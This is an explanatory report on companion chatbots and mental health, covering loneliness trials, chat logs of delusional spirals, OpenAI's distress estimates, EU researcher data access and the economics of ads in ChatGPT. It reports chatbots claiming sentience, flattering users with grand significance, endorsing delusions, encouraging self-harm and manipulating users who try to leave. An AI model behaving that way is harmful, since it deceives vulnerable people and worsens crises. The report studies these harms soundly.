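*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reported that companion chatbots can relieve loneliness for a while. In one experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton, a 15-minute conversation with a friendly, empathetic chatbot made people feel significantly less lonely, and worked about as well as talking to a person. A chatbot that was helpful but not empathetic had a smaller effect, and a useless one had none. A further study found similar benefits when people had such a conversation daily for a week.

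| Trial | What people did | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One 15-minute conversation | Lower straight afterwards |
| UBC News | Daily messages for two weeks | No better than journaling |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations for 28 days | Higher than usual behaviour |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | 0.10 standard deviations lower |

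These results are compatible if conversations with AI comfort people at the time but, over several weeks, replace time with others. The trials support this, since adding AI conversations reduced contact with other people in the French trial and removing AI increased it in the deactivation trial. But the trials used different chatbots and different kinds of participants, and nobody has followed one group long enough to see whether people who are comforted at first later become isolated.

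Observational studies that follow people over time give less clear results. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* tracked more than 2,000 adults for a year. People who increased their use of social chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found evidence only for the reverse, that people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more.

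*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed people twice. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the second survey, those who used them more intensely spent less time with others in person and reported lower wellbeing. But after adjusting for current use and time in person, the study found that neither how intensely people had used chatbots at the first survey nor how much they had confided in them then predicted their later wellbeing. People may simply use chatbots more while they are lonely.

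### Romantic messages and long conversations

Averages from these trials cannot show what happens to the few people who are seriously harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

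The researchers listed 28 codes for what a message might contain, such as a romantic declaration or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. A language model then applied the codes to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of the 560 judgements the researchers checked.

In one count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in just over half of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about a tenth.

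Moore and colleagues also examined which messages came before long conversations. Their method amounts to fitting

$$\log R = a + \beta C + \gamma s + \varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the number of messages left in the conversation, $C$ is 1 if the current message has a given code and 0 if it does not, and $s$ is how far through the conversation the message comes. The rest of the conversation is then $e^{\beta}$ times as long, on average, after a message with the code. For romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, that figure was more than two.

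Romantic messages could be more common in long conversations without affecting their length, so this result doesn't show that the chatbot kept people talking by declaring its love. Suppose one man has 50 conversations about work, each 20 messages long, and 5 late-night conversations, each 200 messages long. One in ten of the late-night messages is romantic, and none of the work messages are.

Halfway through, a late-night conversation has 100 messages left, whether or not the current message is romantic, and a work conversation has 10. Averaged on the logarithmic scale that the formula uses, about 30 messages remain after a message that isn't romantic and 100 after one that is. The formula would therefore give an estimate that romance more than triples the length of the rest of the conversation, but the difference arises only because the romantic messages are all in late-night conversations.

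After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages. A loving reply may therefore often be a sign that the user was already deeply involved. It could still prolong the conversation, and the correlation is a good reason to test whether it does. Researchers could randomly vary whether a chatbot returns a user's affection or kindly declines it, although they would need to take great care with vulnerable people.

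All 19 people had been harmed, so the logs can't show how often this happens or whether similar conversations leave other people unharmed. Chatbots can also help people who are mentally ill. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. This is a weak test of the chatbot, because people on a waiting list get no treatment.

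### Compulsive use and saying goodbye

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports on a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who described themselves as addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. Karen Shen and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as conflict and relapse. Some people couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or said that their work or relationships had suffered.

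Shen's team found three main patterns: role-play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless questions and answers. Only the second clearly involves a bond with the chatbot. The third looks more like the compulsive scrolling that critics blame on feeds. Taking up writing, gaming or drawing helped some people cut down, while relationships with real people helped most for those who had grown attached.

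These posts are good evidence that some people have serious trouble stopping. They can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose posts by people who already thought they might have it. AI addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. Shen's colleague Dongwook Yoon partly blames deliberate design decisions by some companies, but many of the people in the posts were lonely, which could have driven their use regardless of the design.

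In a trial cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. That counts against the idea that companions are addictive for most people, though a trial this small probably included few of the people most at risk.

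Companies can make it harder for users to leave. Users who try to delete a Character.AI account see a pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared…and the memories we have together". A feed company might warn departing users about losing photos, but it could hardly claim a loving relationship with them. Moore and colleagues also cite research by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, who found that companion apps use emotionally manipulative tactics when users try to end a conversation.

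A company could produce such replies without writing them. If it rewarded a model whenever the user sent another message, training would favour any reply that stopped people from leaving, from a fascinating question to a display of hurt feelings. Training on heart reactions had the opposite effect at Meta, where the chatbot learned to say goodbye too soon.

### What changes when the product answers back

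Some harms attributed to feeds, such as the social comparison that probably hurt students when Facebook reached American colleges, depend on seeing other people's posts. A chatbot has no classmates' photos or strangers' angry posts to show. A user can ask it to judge their looks, but they have to raise the subject.

Lost time is a problem with both social media and chatbots. It may matter more with chatbots, because people spend some of their time on Facebook or Instagram in contact with friends. In the French and American trials, AI seems to have replaced some of that contact.

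Other harms have no close equivalent in a feed. A man who posts on Facebook that he has discovered faster-than-light travel will probably get at least one sceptical comment. If he tells only a chatbot, every reply comes from a model that may have learned to praise him. Extremist groups online can also reinforce a false belief, but only once somebody else holds it, whereas a chatbot can develop a theory that only one person believes.

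Attachment also makes a product harder to fix, because changes can upset its users. In OpenAI's survey, power users were slightly more upset than others by changes to ChatGPT's voice or personality, and people in the delusion study devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot from one session to the next. No one was attached to Facebook's old formula when the company stopped counting angry reactions, but thousands of people signed petitions over OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o.

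## Private conversations and who can observe harm

Normally only the user and the company can read a ChatGPT conversation. The harms in those conversations therefore came to light differently from the harms of social media feeds, and people outside the companies still have few ways to measure them.

### How the harms came to light

Researchers studying feeds could start with public material, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with YouTube comments. Others requested posts in bulk through programming interfaces, set up test accounts to see what a platform recommended, or gave volunteers browser extensions that recorded their feeds. None of these methods depends on a harmed person coming forward, and most also include unharmed people for comparison. In 2021, Haugen's leak added Facebook's own research to this evidence.

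OpenAI had the transcripts of ChatGPT conversations, but the first signs of a problem came in emails from users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These people apparently thought their conversations were wonderful. Altman asked some of his staff to look into the emails. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress.

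OpenAI had some earlier warning. In 2020 it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

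In 2025, other users described their experiences on Reddit, spoke to journalists or went to court. Moore and colleagues recount that two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide, and that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December to demand safeguards.

### The ChatGPT crisis cases

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT encouraged one of them, a young mother in Maine, to believe that she could communicate with spirits from another dimension. It persuaded another, a recruiter in Toronto, that his new mathematical formula could break the internet, and suggested that he warn national security agencies. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, talked to it about suicide for weeks. According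 to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. A friend might at least have seen what he wrote if he had posted it publicly.

The count of nearly 50 such crises is almost certainly too low. Reporters could find only cases in which the person or a relative realized that something had gone wrong and was willing to talk. They probably missed people who still believe in their formula and so have no reason to contact a newspaper.

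The count also can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so some will have a crisis by coincidence while using it. If one person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year regardless of technology, that would include 80,000 ChatGPT users. The transcripts are better evidence than the count, because they can show the chatbot endorsing a delusion or elaborating on it. Even then, it is hard to know whether the person would have recovered sooner with a more sceptical chatbot, or with none.

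### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI began searching conversations for signs of distress, and in October 2025 it published its own figures. The percentages below come from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the numbers of people are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
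| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups add up to 2.96 million people, which is probably the source of the figure of about three million a week in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. But OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, they would contain only 1.2 million different people. The total over a year would be higher than in any one week, unless the same people showed these signs every week.

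These are estimates of what software detected, and rare conditions are hard to detect accurately. Suppose a share $\pi$ of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. The software catches a fraction $r$ of them and wrongly flags a fraction $\alpha$ of everyone else. The share of users it flags is then

$$f = r\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)$$

If the software catches 80% of real cases and never flags anyone wrongly, flagging 0.07% of users implies about 700,000 real cases. If it also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 other users, the same 0.07% implies only about 200,000. OpenAI acknowledges having to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates "may change materially". It does not give the rate of missed cases or false alarms, or say whether it corrected the estimates for them.

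Moore and colleagues could check their own software because they had the logs. Two of them read every message it had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent ones. The 51 mistaken flags for violence amount to at least 0.013% of the messages in those logs, which is more than the 0.01% of messages in which OpenAI estimates signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI uses different software on far more ordinary conversations, so it may make fewer mistakes. An outsider would need a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations to find out, but OpenAI has not released one.

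Even if the 0.07% figure were accurate, it would not show whether ChatGPT does harm without a baseline, such as the rate among similar people who do not use ChatGPT. Clinical surveys can't easily provide one because they count diagnoses or symptoms over months or years, not signs in a week of messages. Mental health professionals told the Times that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking, but being prone to it is much more common than being in a crisis. OpenAI also published figures only for the period after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, not for that spring, when the default model was more sycophantic.

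OpenAI could get a good baseline from its A/B tests. It could run the same software on conversations from users of a new model and users of the current one, and compare the share flagged in each group. As long as the error rates were the same in both groups, the difference would be

$$f_1 - f_0 = (r-\alpha)(\pi_1-\pi_0)$$

False alarms would largely cancel out between the groups, so even mediocre software could show whether a model made signs of psychosis more common. To reliably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.084%, the test would need roughly 600,000 users in each group, which is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The error rates might differ a little, for instance if a flattering model encouraged more dramatic role-play that the software mistook for delusion. Only OpenAI can run this test, and it has not published one.

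The company has instead published evidence about ChatGPT's replies. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke its guidelines on these subjects by 65% to 80%. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The replies have probably improved, but OpenAI did not report what happened to the users who received them.

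### Substitutes for the transcripts

Researchers without access to a company's records have to get conversations some other way, and each way distorts the picture differently.

**Donated logs** contain real conversations in full, including what led up to a crisis. Moore and colleagues recruited people through a survey about chatbots causing unintentional harm, a support organization called the Human Line Project, and referrals from journalists. They excluded logs with no evidence of delusions, which was sensible for a study of delusions but left nothing to compare the harmful conversations with. Logs are also donated only if the user recognized the harm, or a relative did and could get into the account.

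Public datasets of chatbot conversations include people who had no complaint. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT through a website to people who let them record and publish the conversations. With about a million conversations, the dataset is useful for studying what people ask and how the chatbot answers. But its users knew that strangers might read what they wrote, and the site was popular with programmers. Someone who has confided in the same ChatGPT account every night for months is unlikely to switch to a public research site. WildChat therefore probably underrepresents the long, intimate conversations that matter most here.

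Simulated users avoid the privacy problem and let researchers test two models with the same invented person. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that mimicked mental health crises and found it much better than before, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has developed simulations of long conversations for its own testing. These tests can reveal a dangerous reply before a real person receives it, but they can't show how often real people say such things or what they do next. Scripts may also make signs of risk too obvious. OpenAI writes that real signs can be subtle and scattered through otherwise ordinary conversations.

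A company can also publish statistics without releasing any conversations. Anthropic's system Clio has a model summarize conversations without personal details, groups similar summaries, and hides groups that are too small to be anonymous. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, are for things like emotional support, advice or companionship, according to Moore and colleagues. Such figures cover ordinary users, unlike donated logs, but the company decides what to count and publish. Hiding small groups protects the privacy of people with unusual problems but makes those problems harder to find. Counting conversations instead of people can also hide one person's decline, which may be spread over hundreds of conversations.

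Courts can force a company to hand over records it wants to keep private. In the copyright case brought by the Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations, despite its privacy objections. The publishers' lawyers and experts can search these for copied articles but can't share them with psychologists. OpenAI reports that a California court has also combined a number of lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. That proceeding may reveal internal documents, as the school districts' case did with Meta's Project Mercury. But lawyers select evidence that helps their clients, and a settlement can end a case before much becomes public, as happened with Character.AI.

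### How different feeds really were

Feeds are also partly hidden from outside observers, so they differ less from private conversations than they may seem to. Even when Facebook posts are public, outsiders can't see the order in which the site shows them to a particular person. Researchers could collect every comment on a YouTube channel and still not know which videos the site had recommended to each commenter. The public learned how many points Facebook gave an angry reaction only because Haugen copied the documents.

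Platforms have made even their public posts harder to study. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list formal EU proceedings against X, Meta, TikTok and the shopping site AliExpress that include suspected failures to give researchers access to public data. The European Commission reached preliminary findings against X on this point in July 2024, and against Meta and TikTok in October 2025.

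Chatbot harms are in one respect easier for the company to observe. A feed's records might show that a girl lingered on photos of thin models, but not what she thought of them. A chat log may contain her fears in her own words, along with the chatbot's replies. A provider that checked its logs could notice a crisis that Instagram would miss. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and can alert parents if their child appears to be planning to harm themselves.

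People may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they expect nobody else to find out. If they think that staff, researchers or their parents might read the conversation, some will say less or stop asking for help. If half of the 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate were flagged by mistake, acting on every flag would also intrude on 280,000 people a week who should not have been flagged. Removing names protects people only partly, since a long conversation can identify someone through their job, town and family quarrels. The best compromise is probably to let independent researchers analyse conversations on a secure system without taking copies away, which EU law already allows for some services.

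### What EU law gives researchers

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as "very large", meaning they have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, a figure that covers only ChatGPT's search function, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

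OpenAI has four months from notification to comply. PPC Land (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* (2026) puts it at the end of January 2027. Either way, researchers could not yet use these rights against it in late 2026.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two routes to data. Paragraph 12 lets them get data that is already publicly accessible on a service, which helps in studying Reddit but is nearly useless for studying private chats. Paragraph 4 lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request non-public data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to mental wellbeing. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of the data they can request, including individual engagement histories and the results of A/B tests. A vetted researcher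 might therefore be able to ask OpenAI for the comparison between models described above, if the company had made it.

The request would go through Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because OpenAI's EU headquarters are in Dublin. The data has to be limited in scope and necessary for the research, according to the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. The regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request, so an application made in January 2027 might not reach OpenAI until late April or May. The company could then ask for changes, for instance because it did not have the data. Commercial interests are not automatically grounds for refusal, but as Tech Policy Press points out, neither the regulator nor the researcher has much opportunity to verify a company's objection.

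Few people have used this route. It opened on 29 October 2025, and PPC Land reports that applicants withdrew six of the eight requests that Germany's regulator had received by the end of that year. The group AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

It is also unclear whether researchers' right to data covers ordinary conversations. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it because it can search the web. OpenAI told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search" counts as the search service under the Act. A conversation about spirits or suicide may involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. This reading is plausible, since the same model writes replies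 with and without search, but neither the Commission nor a court has confirmed it. Companion apps such as Character.AI have no designation, so Article 40 gives researchers no right to their data.

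## Advertising in ChatGPT and the cost of each reply

Outsiders cannot yet inspect the A/B tests that OpenAI uses to choose between models, but they can estimate what the company gains or loses when people use ChatGPT more. Showing someone one more Facebook post costs Meta almost nothing and creates another place for an advertisement. OpenAI has to pay for the computing behind each ChatGPT reply, known as the inference cost, so it can lose money on its heaviest users.

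### What one more message costs

Suppose someone sends $n$ messages a month and each reply costs the company $c$. If they pay a flat monthly fee $F$, the company's profit on them is

$$\text{profit} = F - cn$$

If they pay nothing and advertisers pay an average of $r$ per reply, it is

$$\text{profit} = (r-c)\,n$$

With a flat fee, every extra message reduces that month's profit, and the company loses money on anyone who sends more than $F/c$ messages. With advertising, every extra message raises profit if $r$ is greater than $c$ and increases the loss if $r$ is smaller. For a feed, $c$ is close to zero, so more use nearly always raises profit. Neither formula includes fixed costs such as training the model.

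Estimates of $c$ are rough. Free access to ChatGPT costs OpenAI about $5 per user a year, according to company figures in Frankfurt School's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money* (2026). Asianet Newsable gives ChatGPT 1.2 billion weekly users, and Media News cites an advertising executive's figure of about 2.5 billion messages a day. These figures imply about 760 messages per user a year, or two-thirds of a cent per reply. Free users probably write less than paying ones, so each of their replies may cost closer to one cent.

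A figure for 2025 is consistent with this. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* puts OpenAI's computing costs that year at more than $9 billion. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about one cent per message, although the total covers more than ChatGPT's replies and the number of messages changed during the year. In January 2026, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years* gave a higher estimate of "pennies per query", without citing a source.

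The cost of a reply also varies widely from the average, depending on the task. The investor Tunguz estimates in *Ad-Supported AI Works* that AI coding tools process 10 to 20 times as much text as ordinary chat. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month plan because subscribers used it more than the company had expected. Instagram would be unlikely to lose money because people used it more than expected.

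### Why a flat fee still rewards attachment

A flat fee gives a company a reason to limit messages, but it also gives the company a reason to make people reluctant to cancel. If a subscriber renews each month with probability $\rho$, the subscription lasts $1/(1-\rho)$ months on average, and the expected profit over its whole life is

$$V = \frac{F-cn}{1-\rho}$$

The three subscribers below are invented. Each pays $20 a month, and each reply costs two-thirds of a cent.

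| | Ordinary subscriber | Attached subscriber | Attached subscriber who writes twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages a month | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Chance of renewing | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Profit a month | $16 | $16 | $12 |
| Expected months | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| **Expected total profit** | **$160** | **$320** | **$240** |

Attachment doubles the company's profit if it does not change how much the subscriber writes. Even if it doubles the number of messages, the company comes out $80 ahead. The most profitable subscriber is one who would hate to lose the chatbot but seldom uses it.

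A company can raise renewals by making the chatbot more useful or by encouraging dependence on it, and no one could tell from renewal figures alone which it had done. Subscriptions therefore leave an incentive to encourage dependence, though they remove much of the incentive to prolong conversations. OpenAI released its model most notorious for flattery in April 2025, nearly ten months before ChatGPT carried any advertisements.

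### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman called advertising "a last resort" for OpenAI and described combining it with AI as "uniquely unsettling", according to The Irish Times' *What do ads on ChatGPT tell us about the AI race?* (2026). OpenAI announced its plans for ads on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It presented them as a way to give more people access to AI, alongside ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription at $8 a month in the United States.

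OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February to American adults on the Free and Go plans. It kept ads off more expensive plans. The ads are labeled and appear below ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI can use ChatGPT's memories of earlier conversations to personalize the ads unless the user turns this off.

Advertisers first paid for impressions, meaning each time an ad appeared. The Keyword's *ChatGPT ads international expansion* reported that the price started at $60 per thousand impressions and soon dropped to between $15 and $40. On 5 May, OpenAI began rolling out a self-service tool for advertisers and also let them pay by the click, according to Search Engine Journal. Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT* reported, based on screenshots of the tool, that advertisers could bid between $3 and $5 per click.

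OpenAI's advertising business then grew quickly. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) records that ads had launched in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, and EU users began seeing them on 24 August. By the end of that month, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Media News reported that by early November OpenAI offered ads in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

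OpenAI says free users can turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day. Facebook would have little reason to limit posts in exchange for removing ads, because showing a user fewer posts would barely reduce its costs.

The division between plans means that people who can't afford a subscription are more likely to see ads. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the first detailed study of ChatGPT's advertising found that lower-income users were more exposed to ads.

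### What an advertisement brings in

In the United States, users click on an ad after 0.73% of the replies that carry one. Search Engine Journal reported this figure, which comes from a panel run by the data firm Similarweb. The data cover at most 25 weeks, ending in mid-September. An ad's expected revenue is this click rate times the price of a click. The last column below shows what share of all replies would need an ad to cover a cost of two-thirds of a cent per reply.

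| Price per click | Where the price comes from | Revenue per reply with an ad | Share of replies that would need an ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | Estimate by New Street Research | 3.7 cents | 18% |
| $1.72 | Largest publicly known account | 1.3 cents | 53% |
| $0.26 | Estimated value to online shops | 0.2 cents | Over three ads on every reply |

The analyst firm New Street Research has warned that its own estimate of $5 may be too high, according to Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem*. As a rough check, impressions sell for $15 to $40 per thousand, so an ad earns between 1.5 and 4 cents each time it is shown, which fits the two higher prices in the table.

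A reply with an ad therefore probably covers its cost, but most replies carry none. *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that the advertising firm Adthena found ads on 4.47% of American queries between March and May. At 3.7 cents per ad, the average reply would earn 0.16 cents, about a quarter of what it costs. The research firm eMarketer forecasts a similar 0.2 cents per query for 2026.

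The share has probably risen since May. Search Engine Journal reports that 3% of the American conversations about video games that Comscore tracked on PCs carried an ad in March, and 47% did in June. But a conversation with one ad can contain many replies without any, and people who talk about games are unusually attractive to certain advertisers.

For now, OpenAI seems to lose money on an average extra message from a free user, but this varies greatly by message. A brief question about running shoes may be profitable, while an hour-long conversation about personal troubles uses a lot of computing and gives advertisers little to sell. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI also tries to keep ads away from sensitive or emotionally vulnerable conversations. Ads alone therefore give it little reason to prolong the conversations that worry psychologists most, though it could still profit from those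 users if they later returned with shopping questions.

These incentives could change within a few years. eMarketer expects revenue per query to reach 4.1 cents by 2030, according to Digiday's *Why OpenAI's ad business is still a work in progress*. If a reply still costs about a cent or less by then, each extra message would be profitable on average, as each extra post is in a social media feed.

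### OpenAI's promises and the comparison with Facebook

OpenAI published a set of principles with its January announcement, including "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (Reece, 2026). The company also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. It said it would "prioritize user trust and user experience over revenue", according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users*.

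OpenAI can optimize for return visits, or for approval in the form of thumbs-up ratings, without breaking its promise about time. Someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day adds little to time spent but counts as a daily active user, and OpenAI set a target for daily active users in 2025. Keeping the promise also costs OpenAI little while it loses money on the average free message.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the advertising test began. In a New York Times essay that February, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she wrote that Facebook had once promised people control over their data and a say in its policies, but that these promises eroded as it pursued advertising revenue. She thought that OpenAI's first ads would probably follow its principles, but that the company was giving itself strong financial reasons to override them later. She was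 especially concerned because people had told ChatGPT things about their health, relationships and beliefs that they would not have posted on Facebook.

Other critics make a similar argument about incentives. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, says that ads bring in a second customer, the advertiser, who has more money than the user. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* cites an early paper in which Google's founders wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. They went on to build the most successful one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, has asked how ads fit with an assistant that people are supposed to trust. Rivals have a commercial interest in raising doubts, and Anthropic has advertised its chatbot as ad-free.

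Hitzig's comparison is persuasive as a warning about promises, because what she describes could happen even if OpenAI is sincere today. It is weaker at explaining where engagement optimization comes from. Facebook's managers protected their interaction metric partly because people were posting less, and OpenAI made its sycophancy mistake while it depended on subscriptions and investors. Advertising gives a company another reason to want people back every day, but a company without advertising can make many of the same mistakes.

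### Whether people have used ChatGPT more

Average time per daily user on ChatGPT fell 18%, from 25.2 minutes on 2 March 2026 to 20.6 minutes on 11 May, according to figures from the data firm Apptopia reported by Digiday. Among the heaviest tenth of users, it fell 14.5%. If ads had led OpenAI to make ChatGPT more engaging, people might be expected to spend longer on it.

This is only weak evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise. Fewer than a fifth of eligible American users saw an ad on a given day in March, so advertising probably had little effect on total use. People may also have needed less time because the answers improved, or they may have switched to other chatbots for some tasks. OpenAI could also have tried to increase time spent and failed.

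New users could lower the average even if nobody cut down. But if newcomers spent ten minutes a day and everyone else stayed at 25.2 minutes, newcomers would have to make up 30% of daily users to explain the whole fall. That would be remarkable growth in ten weeks, so new users probably explain only part of the fall.

A second set of figures could seem to support the critics. In mid-May, ads from leading advertisers typically appeared at the seventh or eighth turn of a conversation. By 8 June, they appeared between the 14th and 22nd turns, according to Similarweb data in PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don't Exist in Traditional Search* (2026). Perhaps OpenAI was drawing people into longer conversations to show them ads at the end.

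A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had just begun charging for clicks, which makes it worth waiting to show an ad until someone has compared products and is nearly ready to buy. Similarweb also found that 46% of people who started with no interest in buying anything showed some by the end of the conversation. The figures cover a few large advertisers and are not evidence that conversations got longer.

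Long conversations would also be an expensive way to sell ads. Fifteen replies at two-thirds of a cent each cost ten cents, while one ad brings in 3.7 cents, even at New Street's generous price. But by the 14th turn, the company has already paid for the earlier replies, and one more reply with an ad would net about three cents. The company would therefore gain from keeping people a little longer when they seem about to buy.

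Software can learn to pick such moments without changing the chatbot's replies. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a system for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot in which one component determines whether an ad would suit a given turn and another selects what to show. In a 20-day online experiment, the system raised revenue per thousand by 22% and ad coverage by 74%. This optimization is much like feed ranking, but it applies only to the ads.

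In a March update to the same post, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads. It could learn more by randomly keeping some eligible users free of ads and comparing how much the two groups use ChatGPT. Even a full comparison would show only how people react to ads. To find out whether OpenAI had changed the chatbot to suit its advertising business, outsiders would need to know what it rewarded in training and which results it used to decide each launch.

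### Whether ads can pay for free users

*Can Advertising Fund Free AI?* is an October 2026 working paper by two marketing researchers, Maximilian Kaiser in Vienna and Christian Schulze in Frankfurt. They used traffic and sales data from 1,898 online shops, with nearly ten billion visits over 60 weeks. Search Engine Journal describes the results in detail in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.*

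Among 102 advertisers with full sales records, a visit from a ChatGPT ad in American traffic produced $0.89 in sales on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. Of the ChatGPT visits, 0.37% led to a purchase, compared with 1.17% of the Google visits. Of the 87 advertisers that used both, 84 earned less per visit from ChatGPT, and 73 made no sales from it.

Kaiser and Schulze then worked out what a ChatGPT click would have to cost to match Google's return. The median Google click in their cost data cost $0.72, so the matching price is

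$$\$0.72 \times \frac{0.89}{2.45} \approx \$0.26$$

The largest publicly known ChatGPT account paid $1.72, more than six times the estimate of $0.26. Both prices are uncertain. The $1.72 comes from a single account's spending over 15 days. For the $0.26 estimate, a single advertiser brought in 76% of the ChatGPT revenue, and resampling the advertisers gave estimates from $0.05 to $0.57. Even the highest of these is only a third of $1.72, so it seems fairly safe to conclude that this account overpaid, if its clicks were typical.

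The comparison is descriptive, because advertisers chose whether to buy ChatGPT ads. It also counts only sales during the tracked visit, which may undervalue an ad that someone sees early in their research. Shopping's share of American spending on ChatGPT ads fell from 38% in April to 20% in September, while software and financial services grew, according to Digiday. A software company that wins a contract lasting years could sensibly pay far more for a click than a shoe shop could. Only about a fifth of the 102 sites sold services, software, education or finance, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads*, so the study provides less evidence about those advertisers.

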